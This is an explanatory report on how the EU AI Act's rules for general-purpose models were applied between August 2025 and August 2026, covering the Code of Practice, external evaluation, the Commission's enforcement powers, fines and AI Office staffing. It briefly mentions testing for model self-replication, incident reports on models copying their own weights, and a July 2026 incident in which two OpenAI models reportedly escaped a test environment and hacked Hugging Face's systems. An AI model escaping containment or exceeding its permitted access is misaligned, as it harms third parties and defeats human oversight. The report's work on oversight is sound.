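# How AI developers prepared for EU enforcement: external model assessment between August 2025 and August 2026

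## The duties, the dates and the meaning of early compliance

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts began to apply at different times, according to the first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. One chapter deals with the large models those products are built on and the companies that develop them.

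Those companies have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine them for breaches only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, they had to decide, among other things, whether to let outsiders test their models before release, and how extensively.

### Which models, which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different products. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on the model GPT-5.

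The definition contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is about the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which is small by current standards. There are exceptions in both directions, because the definition depends on generality, which computation only approximates. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

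The Act calls the responsible company the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. The company's headquarters can be anywhere, so a Californian developer that sells access to Europeans over the internet is a provider. A European firm that buys licences for its staff is not. A business that modifies someone else's model usually isn't a provider either. The European Commission treats it as one only if the modification uses at least roughly a third of the computation that went into the original model, and few modifications use that much.

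The Act classes a much smaller group of models as posing systemic risk, which means large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

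A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The provider may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Citing good safeguards will generally not help, because the Commission holds that safeguards make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it.

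In July 2025 CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this category, and the group has grown since. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The heavier duties, which at first applied to a handful of very large laboratories, may therefore soon apply to companies with far less experience of safety testing.

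### What the Act requires of them

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, ready for the authorities. It must give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

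Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. In the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces (the institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and maintains a reference site on the Act), they must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
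- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The first of these matters most for outside assessment, but it leaves open who does the evaluating. The closest the Act comes to an answer is *Recital 114* in its preamble, which refers to testing, as appropriate, "through internal or independent external testing". A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, and this one treats internal and external testing as alternatives. On the wording alone, a provider could satisfy Article 55 by having its own staff do all the testing, provided they did it well.

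The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees compliance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as having sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. National regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act. The Office has no separate legal personality. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, so the Commission issues any fines to providers.

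### The Code

CSET found the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out their duties. What would count as having assessed and mitigated a systemic risk? The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, little more than three weeks before the duties began. It is voluntary. A provider may follow it to demonstrate compliance or may show that it complies by other adequate means. (The "presumption of conformity" that some summaries attach to the Code, CSET's among them, belongs under the Act to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.)

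The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. It is by far the longest chapter, and it calls for two documents from these providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Safety and Security Framework sets out how a company assesses and reduces systemic risk in general, and a Model Report applies that approach to one model and goes to the AI Office before the model's release.

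This chapter also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to their own staff, in a clause quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) names two exceptions: a model already shown to be comparably safe, and a provider that made reasonable efforts and could not find an evaluator.

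The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
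| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The year's delay comes from Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act applies. It brought the chapters on general-purpose models and on penalties forward to 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which allows fines against providers of these models.

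The last row of the table, which gives models from before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, may also cover newer releases. The European Commission counts all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and most expensive stage of training) as one model, whatever names the company sells them under. A release with a new name in early 2026 could therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025. The Commission accepts that telling the cases apart may require technical details that companies do not publish. For some releases in the period, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the duties applied yet.

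Reports in 2026 that the EU had delayed its AI law also cause confusion. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as the ones employers use in hiring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading it as a broad pause. While the law was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the day after.

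### What counts as external assessment

External assessment here means that people outside the company examine a particular model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards and reach their own judgement. These assessors may work for a government institute, a university, a non-profit or a commercial testing firm.

One example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Before the release, OpenAI gave METR, a Californian research non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, access to the model. METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks and found that it succeeded about half the time on those that METR estimated would take a skilled person a little over two hours. From this result and background information from OpenAI, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it had examined, one of which was a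 model copying itself and operating beyond anyone's control. METR published its own account after OpenAI had reviewed the text.

OpenAI's staff also did internal testing, running many tests on the same model. Internal testing can be just as skilled as external testing, and insiders usually have better access and more time. But the testers work for the company that wants to release the model, and that company decides which results anyone else sees. The boundary between internal and external testing can be unclear. A contractor who runs the developer's own test script and hands back a score is only formally external, and even METR's work on GPT-5 depended on what OpenAI chose to share.

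An audit of the company, unlike a test of its model, checks whether the firm follows its own procedures, such as running evaluations on time or having the right person sign off on a release. A company with a dangerous model could pass if its procedures were weak and it followed them, while testers could find nothing alarming in a model from a company with messy records. The Code's clause on independent external evaluators concerns tests of models, so a certificate about a company's management would not meet it.

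### What was early about it

Anticipatory compliance means acting on a rule before anyone can enforce it. People usually picture a business that learns a new law will apply in a year and starts to prepare. They often describe the year from August 2025 this way. The Future of Life Institute called it a "grace period" at the outset, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still used the phrase in December 2026 for the time in which providers could prepare.

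A developer that properly evaluated a new model above the 10^25 threshold between August 2025 and August 2026 was meeting a duty already in force, and was early only in the sense that penalties were not yet available. A provider that released such a model in October 2025 without evaluating it for systemic risk would have breached Article 55 on the day of release, but the Commission could not yet have acted on the breach. Just before the enforcement powers arrived, Soares (2026) wrote in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the obligations had applied since the previous year, but that only now could the Commission investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Office had also promised to treat signatories who did not yet fulfil every commitment as acting in good faith.

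Outside testing complicates this because the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, but the demand for an independent external evaluator comes from the Code, which companies choose to sign. When OpenAI or Anthropic brought in outside testers after signing, it was keeping a commitment it had made as its chosen way of meeting Article 55. Meta had the same duty to evaluate any new model above the threshold, but it had made no promise about who would do the work. If Meta hired an outside tester, it did more than the text of the Act required, though the result might well have helped it show that its own means of compliance were adequate.

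Early compliance usually means meeting a requirement before it applies. In early 2026, this was possible only for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, including later releases from the same pre-training run. Their providers had until August 2027 to comply, so a provider that met the Act's requirements for such a model in early 2026 did so before either the duty or the fines applied.

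## Obligations without fines: the legal position and the AI Office's supervision

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Commission could not fine providers or force them to hand over documents, open a model to testing or take one off the market. Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, lists the parts of the Act that apply early. The chapter with the investigative powers is not on the list, so those powers began on the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026.

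The European Commission did have one formal power, which was to decide how models were classified. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers, it noted that from 2 August 2025 it could designate a model as posing systemic risk, or reject a provider's argument that its model didn't belong in that group (European Commission, 2025). It could therefore put a company under the heavier duties, but could not force it to show whether it was meeting them.

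### The powers that arrived in August 2026

The request for information is the mildest of the new powers. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. That could include an outside tester's report that the provider never published. The Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline for its request, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

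*Article 92* also allows the Commission to test a model itself, once the AI Office has consulted the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may do so if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It can investigate such risk without suspecting that the provider has broken a rule.

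Either the AI Office's own staff or independent experts may do the testing, and the provider must give them access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were trying. METR's test of GPT-5 depended on what OpenAI chose to share, but an evaluator working for the Commission should, at least on paper, not be limited in that way.

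Finding such evaluators may be harder. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but organisations that can test the most advanced models have often learned how by working with the developers. A provider may also submit reasoned objections to the Commission's choice of expert.

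Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring a request can lead to a fine. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

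The clause on complying with obligations mentions Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 is about the EU representatives that foreign providers must appoint) but, oddly, not Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models for systemic risk. On that wording, the Commission cannot use this clause to order a provider to carry out a missing evaluation. It could still fine the provider for the omission. It could also evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and demand mitigation if the results raised serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not require such concern, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as all measures must be.

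In urgent cases, the European Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must see a risk of serious damage and a breach that is apparent at first sight. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission had its enforcement powers for eight days before it had the detailed procedure for using them.

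### The fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. Lawfare put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

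A provider can incur a fine in four ways:

- by breaching the relevant provisions of the Act;
- by failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
- by failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
- by refusing access for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all four grounds for a fine, although Lawfare gave a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to provide information or access.

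To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company that tested its model competently but missed a danger would have a defence that would be hard to make without any testing. When setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

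### Two statements about good faith

The Commission could not impose fines during this period, but it still had to decide how to treat companies that had not yet fully implemented the Code. The two answers it published are slightly inconsistent.

The European Commission's Q&A about the Code is more generous to providers who adhere to the Code but do not fully implement all of its commitments "immediately after signing". The AI Office would not consider them to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It would assume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. From 2 August 2026, however, the Commission would enforce full compliance with fines. This text was still on the page when the Commission last updated it, on 20 July 2026.

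The other answer is on a page for companies that want to sign. There the European Commission was more guarded, saying the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat such a shortfall as a broken commitment. This answer also includes the promise of good faith and collaboration, but not the sentence about violating the Act. The Commission explained that the Code had only just come out and that some measures, such as the cybersecurity ones, take time.

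The Q&A covers both the voluntary commitments and the law behind them, while the signing page covers only the commitments and leaves the AI Office room to decide otherwise. The difference could matter if the Commission tried to fine a signatory for something it did that year, because EU courts can protect a company that relied on a precise and unconditional assurance from an EU institution. The Q&A's "will not reproach them" comes fairly close to such an assurance, unlike the signing page's "not necessarily".

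Neither text specifies how long "immediately after signing" lasts. A company that signed in July 2025 and had not found an outside evaluator by September was clearly still within that period. If the same company released another model in June 2026, again without an outside evaluator or a good explanation, it could hardly use the Code's newness as an excuse.

Companies that had not signed, such as Meta, received neither assurance. The guidelines, which apply to every provider, were more lenient towards them than the two statements suggest. The European Commission accepted in the guidelines that providers might not be able to implement everything straight after 2 August 2025, whether they followed the Code or "alternative adequate measures". It invited providers that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies that had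 never released a model with systemic risk. But it did not promise non-signatories that it would refrain from calling a shortfall a violation.

Non-signatories also had to tell the Commission what measures they were taking and explain why these satisfied the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing the measures with the Code. They could expect more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models.

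During the year from 2 August 2025, the Commission could not act against anyone, signatory or not, so the assurances to signatories mattered mainly if the Commission later examined conduct from that year. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore overstates the difference when it describes a potential "two-tier system", in which signatories had a year's protection and everyone else faced "immediate legal risk". It also gives 2 August 2025 as the end of the grace period, when that was the day it began.

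The European Commission offered all providers some leniency on external testing, with no end date. It planned to take into account "during enforcement" that the field of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. If necessary, the AI Office would work out a common approach for them. A provider whose external evaluation looks thin by later standards can therefore cite the Commission's statement, even for a model released after August 2026. The statement is much less help to a provider that arranged no evaluation of any kind.

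### Can the Commission punish what happened during the year?

Whether the Commission could act on an earlier breach depends largely on whether the breach was still continuing when its enforcement powers took effect. Most of a provider's duties continue after release. Documentation has to stay up to date, cybersecurity has to stay adequate, and the Article 55 duty to evaluate the model is not tied to the release date. A provider that skipped the evaluation in late 2025 and still had not done it on 2 August 2026 was therefore in breach, and the Commission could act. The Commission described its plan in the same way, saying it would enforce with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date".

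A provider might have released a model without evaluating it, then done the evaluation properly a few months later, before August 2026. The Commission's sentence about providers who are not compliant "on that date" does not cover this case, because the breach had already ended. But the Commission did not rule out acting against such a provider, and in the same paragraph it insisted that the lack of enforcement did not call the duties themselves into question.

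The procedural rules give some support to a stricter reading. The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from the day it stops. The rules make no exception for conduct before August 2026. Taken alone, they would allow the Commission to fine a developer until November 2030 for a lapse in November 2025.

But a time limit only sets when a power expires, and does not show that the power covered the conduct. Article 101 did not apply in November 2025, so there was no penalty at that time, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable when the offence was committed. This rule concerns criminal offences, though EU courts have applied the same principle to fines in competition cases. The Commission could reply that the duty was in force and that the fines had been in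 the published text since 2024, so no company could claim surprise. The company's argument looks considerably stronger, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

The size of a fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, but Article 101 does not settle how to count a breach that began before August 2026 and continued after it. If a provider released a model in November 2025 without evaluating it and put this right in October 2026, the infringement could be counted as eleven months, because the duty existed throughout, or as two, because fines were possible only from August 2026.

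Lawyers advising providers have so far focused on current compliance. In August 2026, Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm with an AI practice in Brussels, advised clients to establish which of their models the rules already cover, record their reasoning, and check that their documentation is complete and consistent. The firm did not discuss fines for earlier conduct.

Records from August 2025 to August 2026 matter however the law treats breaches from that period. The Commission can now ask how a provider tested a model in late 2025, and a misleading answer is a new breach with its own fine.

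### Three invented cases

A developer that released a model in Europe in June 2025, trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, would not be in breach on 2 August 2026 even if nobody had evaluated the model for systemic risk. The developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that date to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Even then, it need not retrain the model to correct something in the model's past if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, though it must use its copyright policy and summary of training content to disclose and justify the gap.

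The AI Office might still contact the developer before August 2027. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without suspecting a breach, and a release date of June 2025 does not make a model less dangerous. The developer could answer that Article 111, which sets the 2027 date, postpones all its obligations under the Act, including the obligation to grant access, and neither reading is obviously wrong.

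Suppose that a second developer released a similar model in November 2025, also without an evaluation. Because the model was already in training on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected the developer to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August. The duty to evaluate applied on release, so the developer was in breach from then on, and the Commission could fine it from 2 August 2026 if nothing had changed. If the developer had commissioned a sound evaluation in May 2026, or withdrawn the model in June, the breach would have ended before the Commission's powers began, and a fine would be doubtful for the reasons above. If it had signed the Code, it could also cite the two good-faith statements.

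In the third case, the developer of the June 2025 model releases a much more capable version under a new name in February 2026. Its deadline depends on whether the new version came from a new pre-training run. If the developer built on the original run, the 2027 date still applies, however large the improvement. If it carried out a new run, its duties began with the February 2026 release, and it could be fined from August 2026.

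The answer changes again if another company updates the model using more than a third of the original's training compute, because that company then becomes a provider itself, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* also describes. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. A company that exceeded it in February 2026 would be releasing its own model and could hardly rely on the original's release date.

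### Supervision by conversation

The AI Office had no powers to compel anyone, so it relied on what providers sent it and what they were willing to discuss. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the guidelines, lists what providers should submit through a secure channel called EU SEND. All providers of models with systemic risk had to notify the Office of those models and report serious incidents. They could also use the channel to ask the Commission to reconsider a classification. Signatories submitted their Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports, while non-signatories submitted accounts of how they meant to comply.

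Under the European Commission's guidelines, incident reports should cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the model's parameters, and cases in which the model copies its own parameters to an outside system. The Commission also expected providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively on their work in general, and encouraged them to cooperate informally while a model was still in training.

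The AI Office followed up through what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal talks with a provider's staff about how they assess and reduce systemic risk. The Office described these talks as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission's published answer about what would change in August 2026. It said the talks would continue after 2 August and, if anything, intensify, and that it would keep its formal powers for cases in which talks were not enough. The answer does not include the number of dialogues held or reports received.

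During the year, the AI Office had only informal technical compliance dialogues available to it, which differ from the structured dialogues that Articles 91 to 93 provide for. A structured dialogue is a step before a formal request. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, an invitation to one also restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine. The rules do not list technical compliance dialogues among the actions that have this effect.

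The AI Office also set up a Signatory Taskforce, where it and the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it. The taskforce suits questions that several companies share, such as how much detail a Model Report needs, while confidential test results are better suited to talks with a single provider.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, described the supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He has an interest in good relations with the regulator, but his account is consistent with the Commission's own.

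Because the AI Office had no right to test a model, it learned about the model's dangers largely from the company selling it. The main check on the company's account was an outside evaluator, if the company had hired one and the evaluator's findings reached the Office in full.

### Building a team

The AI Office could make little use of its formal powers without staff able to run the tests and understand the results. In May 2024, the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before the duties began, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85, of whom some 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 working on the Act alone.

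Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025, with the duties already in force, the Office had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It had attracted some well-regarded researchers, including people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December.

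Pay was one reason the Office struggled to hire. It advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Only EU citizens could apply, and hiring took months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. The UK institute, which can hire most nationalities for many technical roles, had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Transformer found that at least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the institute does research and testing and doesn't enforce a law, but both were looking for the same kind of expert.

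By mid-2026 the AI Office was roughly the size that the Commission had announced two years before. It had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a reply from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to a member of the European Parliament. Just before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The two counts may come from different dates or include different people, but both are well below what critics wanted.

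Scientific support also arrived late. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement at the end of July 2026, it cited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose alerts can prompt an evaluation. The panel had only recently held its first meeting. The Commission also named its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI-enabled systems.

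The European Commission's procedural rules also allow it to bring in outside testers. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, keep a standing list of experts who have answered an open call, or buy evaluations through ordinary public procurement. Outside testers should help a small unit cover subjects it does not know well, such as biological weapons. The unit still needs its own staff to decide what to test and judge whether a contractor did the testing properly.

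### Was it enough?

Many people thought the Office had too few staff. In May 2026 Lawfare called it "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and added that the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models was even more limited. It cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech site concluded that with 36 officials, enforcement would be selective and mostly follow complaints.

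The staffing figures partly support this worry. If tens of models pass the 10^25 threshold, as Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, a unit of 36 to 40 people has perhaps one or two people per model. The same staff also have to read Frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and hold the compliance dialogues. They could examine a few models in depth, but for the rest they would have to rely on evaluations that the providers did or commissioned. The quality of outside testing therefore matters to the regulator as well as to the public.

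Virkkunen answered such doubts for the Commission. Pisonero Hernández reported that she cited the staff's numbers and technical backgrounds, as well as help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen also pointed out that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. In its published answer on enforcement, the Commission likewise maintained that the AI Office had established the "structures and competencies" it needed. These are reasonable points about a young office, but they do not show how many models it could test at once. The criticism continued in October, when Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced complaints at home about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

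An incident in July 2026 had already tested the cooperative approach. Stan reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a corporate blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The break-in happened days before those powers took effect, when the Office could question OpenAI but could not compel it to answer.

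## What signing the Code gives a developer in law

A provider that signs the Code gets a recognised way of showing the Commission that it complies with the Act. It does not get a presumption of conformity, contrary to several summaries of the Code.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on standards, such a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which must then prove that a product does not comply. A provider that relies on the Code can only offer evidence, which the Commission may find too weak.

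A developer that hires outside testers exactly as the Code asks must still persuade the Commission that the tests were state of the art, as Article 55 requires, if the Commission suspects they were not. Following the Code is probably a good argument in the developer's favour. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on model evaluation, the law would presume that it had met its duty, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. This difference is smaller if the Commission wants to impose a fine, because it then has to prove a breach in either case. The presumption would help a developer most earlier, when the Commission asks it to demonstrate compliance and decides whether to look further.

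### The wording of the Act

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) are almost identical, except that the first covers the duties of all providers and the second covers the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Under Article 55(2) (reproduced in full in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Relying on a code is therefore optional and temporary. It is a way to prove compliance, so the provider still has to carry out the duty itself.

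Under the next sentence, compliance with European harmonised standards "grants providers the presumption of conformity", but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". A standard that dealt only with cybersecurity would therefore give no presumption about model evaluation. Article 40, the Act's general provision on standards, has the same limit, according to the copy on the legal website SpringLex.

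Under that paragraph, providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

The lawmakers dealt with codes and standards in consecutive sentences and mentioned the presumption only in the one about standards, so they probably did not mean it to cover both. Recital 117, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* page, likewise says that providers "should be able to rely on" codes, while a harmonised standard should give them the presumption once the AI Office has found it suitable. The Code's own objectives acknowledge that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

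Read literally, the word "until" would stop providers from relying on the Code as soon as the standards bodies published a standard. The presumption of conformity would begin only months later, once the Commission had reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Probably nobody intended this gap, and for general-purpose models it is a distant problem.

### How the looser reading spread

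Within days of the Code's publication, lawyers at DLA Piper correctly warned on the firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge (2025), that adherence "does not reward organizations with a legal presumption of conformity".

The Act lets the Code fill the gap until standards arrive, but does not give it the same legal force as a standard. Before the Code was written, Farrell and Shamir (2024), who worked with the think tank Pour Demain, argued otherwise in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*. They described the future Code as a placeholder for standards and concluded that following it would "serve as a presumption of conformity" in the meantime.

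Later summaries repeated the claim, including CSET's and an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). The OECD entry, which an analyst last updated on 28 July 2026, also describes a code with four chapters, performance indicators for every obligation and a final version "targeted for May 2025". The published Code has three chapters and no formal performance indicators, so the entry is probably based on a description of a draft.

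One day earlier, the Digital Omnibus, which contradicts it, had entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council stated that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not an operative rule, and one written in 2026 cannot strictly settle what lawmakers meant in 2024. But the same two institutions passed the original Act, and the recital is consistent with the Act's wording. A court would need a strong reason to decide otherwise, and the summaries contain none.

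A policy argument also supports the narrower effect. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry that the discretion the Act leaves to providers, and industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little human supervision). Model providers had a privileged place in drafting the Code, including their own workshops with the chairs. If adherence created a presumption of conformity, the Commission would have to rebut a presumption based on a text that the regulated companies had helped to shape.

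### The adequacy opinion

Article 56(6) originally gave the authorities two ways to endorse a code. The AI Office and the AI Board could assess whether it covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their assessment. The Commission could also adopt an implementing act to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union".

To give the Code "general validity", the Commission would have needed to put an implementing act, which is binding EU law, to a committee of member state representatives. The Act did not define the term. It might have meant only that providers anywhere in the EU could rely on the Code. On a stronger reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. General validity would not have created a presumption of conformity on either reading, because the Act attaches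 that presumption to standards.

On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion on the Code rather than the implementing act that DLA Piper's lawyers had expected. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It noted the lack of formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now. It added that taking part in the Code does not replace other duties under EU law, particularly on copyright. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, recorded that the Commission left the AI Board to issue its own assessment and kept the Code open to later monitoring and change. The Board also found the Code adequate.

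The opinion assessed the Code's text, so the Commission would find it awkward to argue later that the Safety and Security chapter leaves out part of Article 55. The opinion did not assess whether any developer, such as OpenAI, has followed the chapter.

The Commission appears never to have adopted an implementing act approving the Code, and it has been unable to do so since July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus removed the power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes with such limited legal effect do not strictly need this kind of approval, which suggests that the Commission had not already approved one. The new Article 56(6) makes the Commission responsible for the adequacy assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Omnibus kept a separate power in Article 56(9), which allows the Commission to impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

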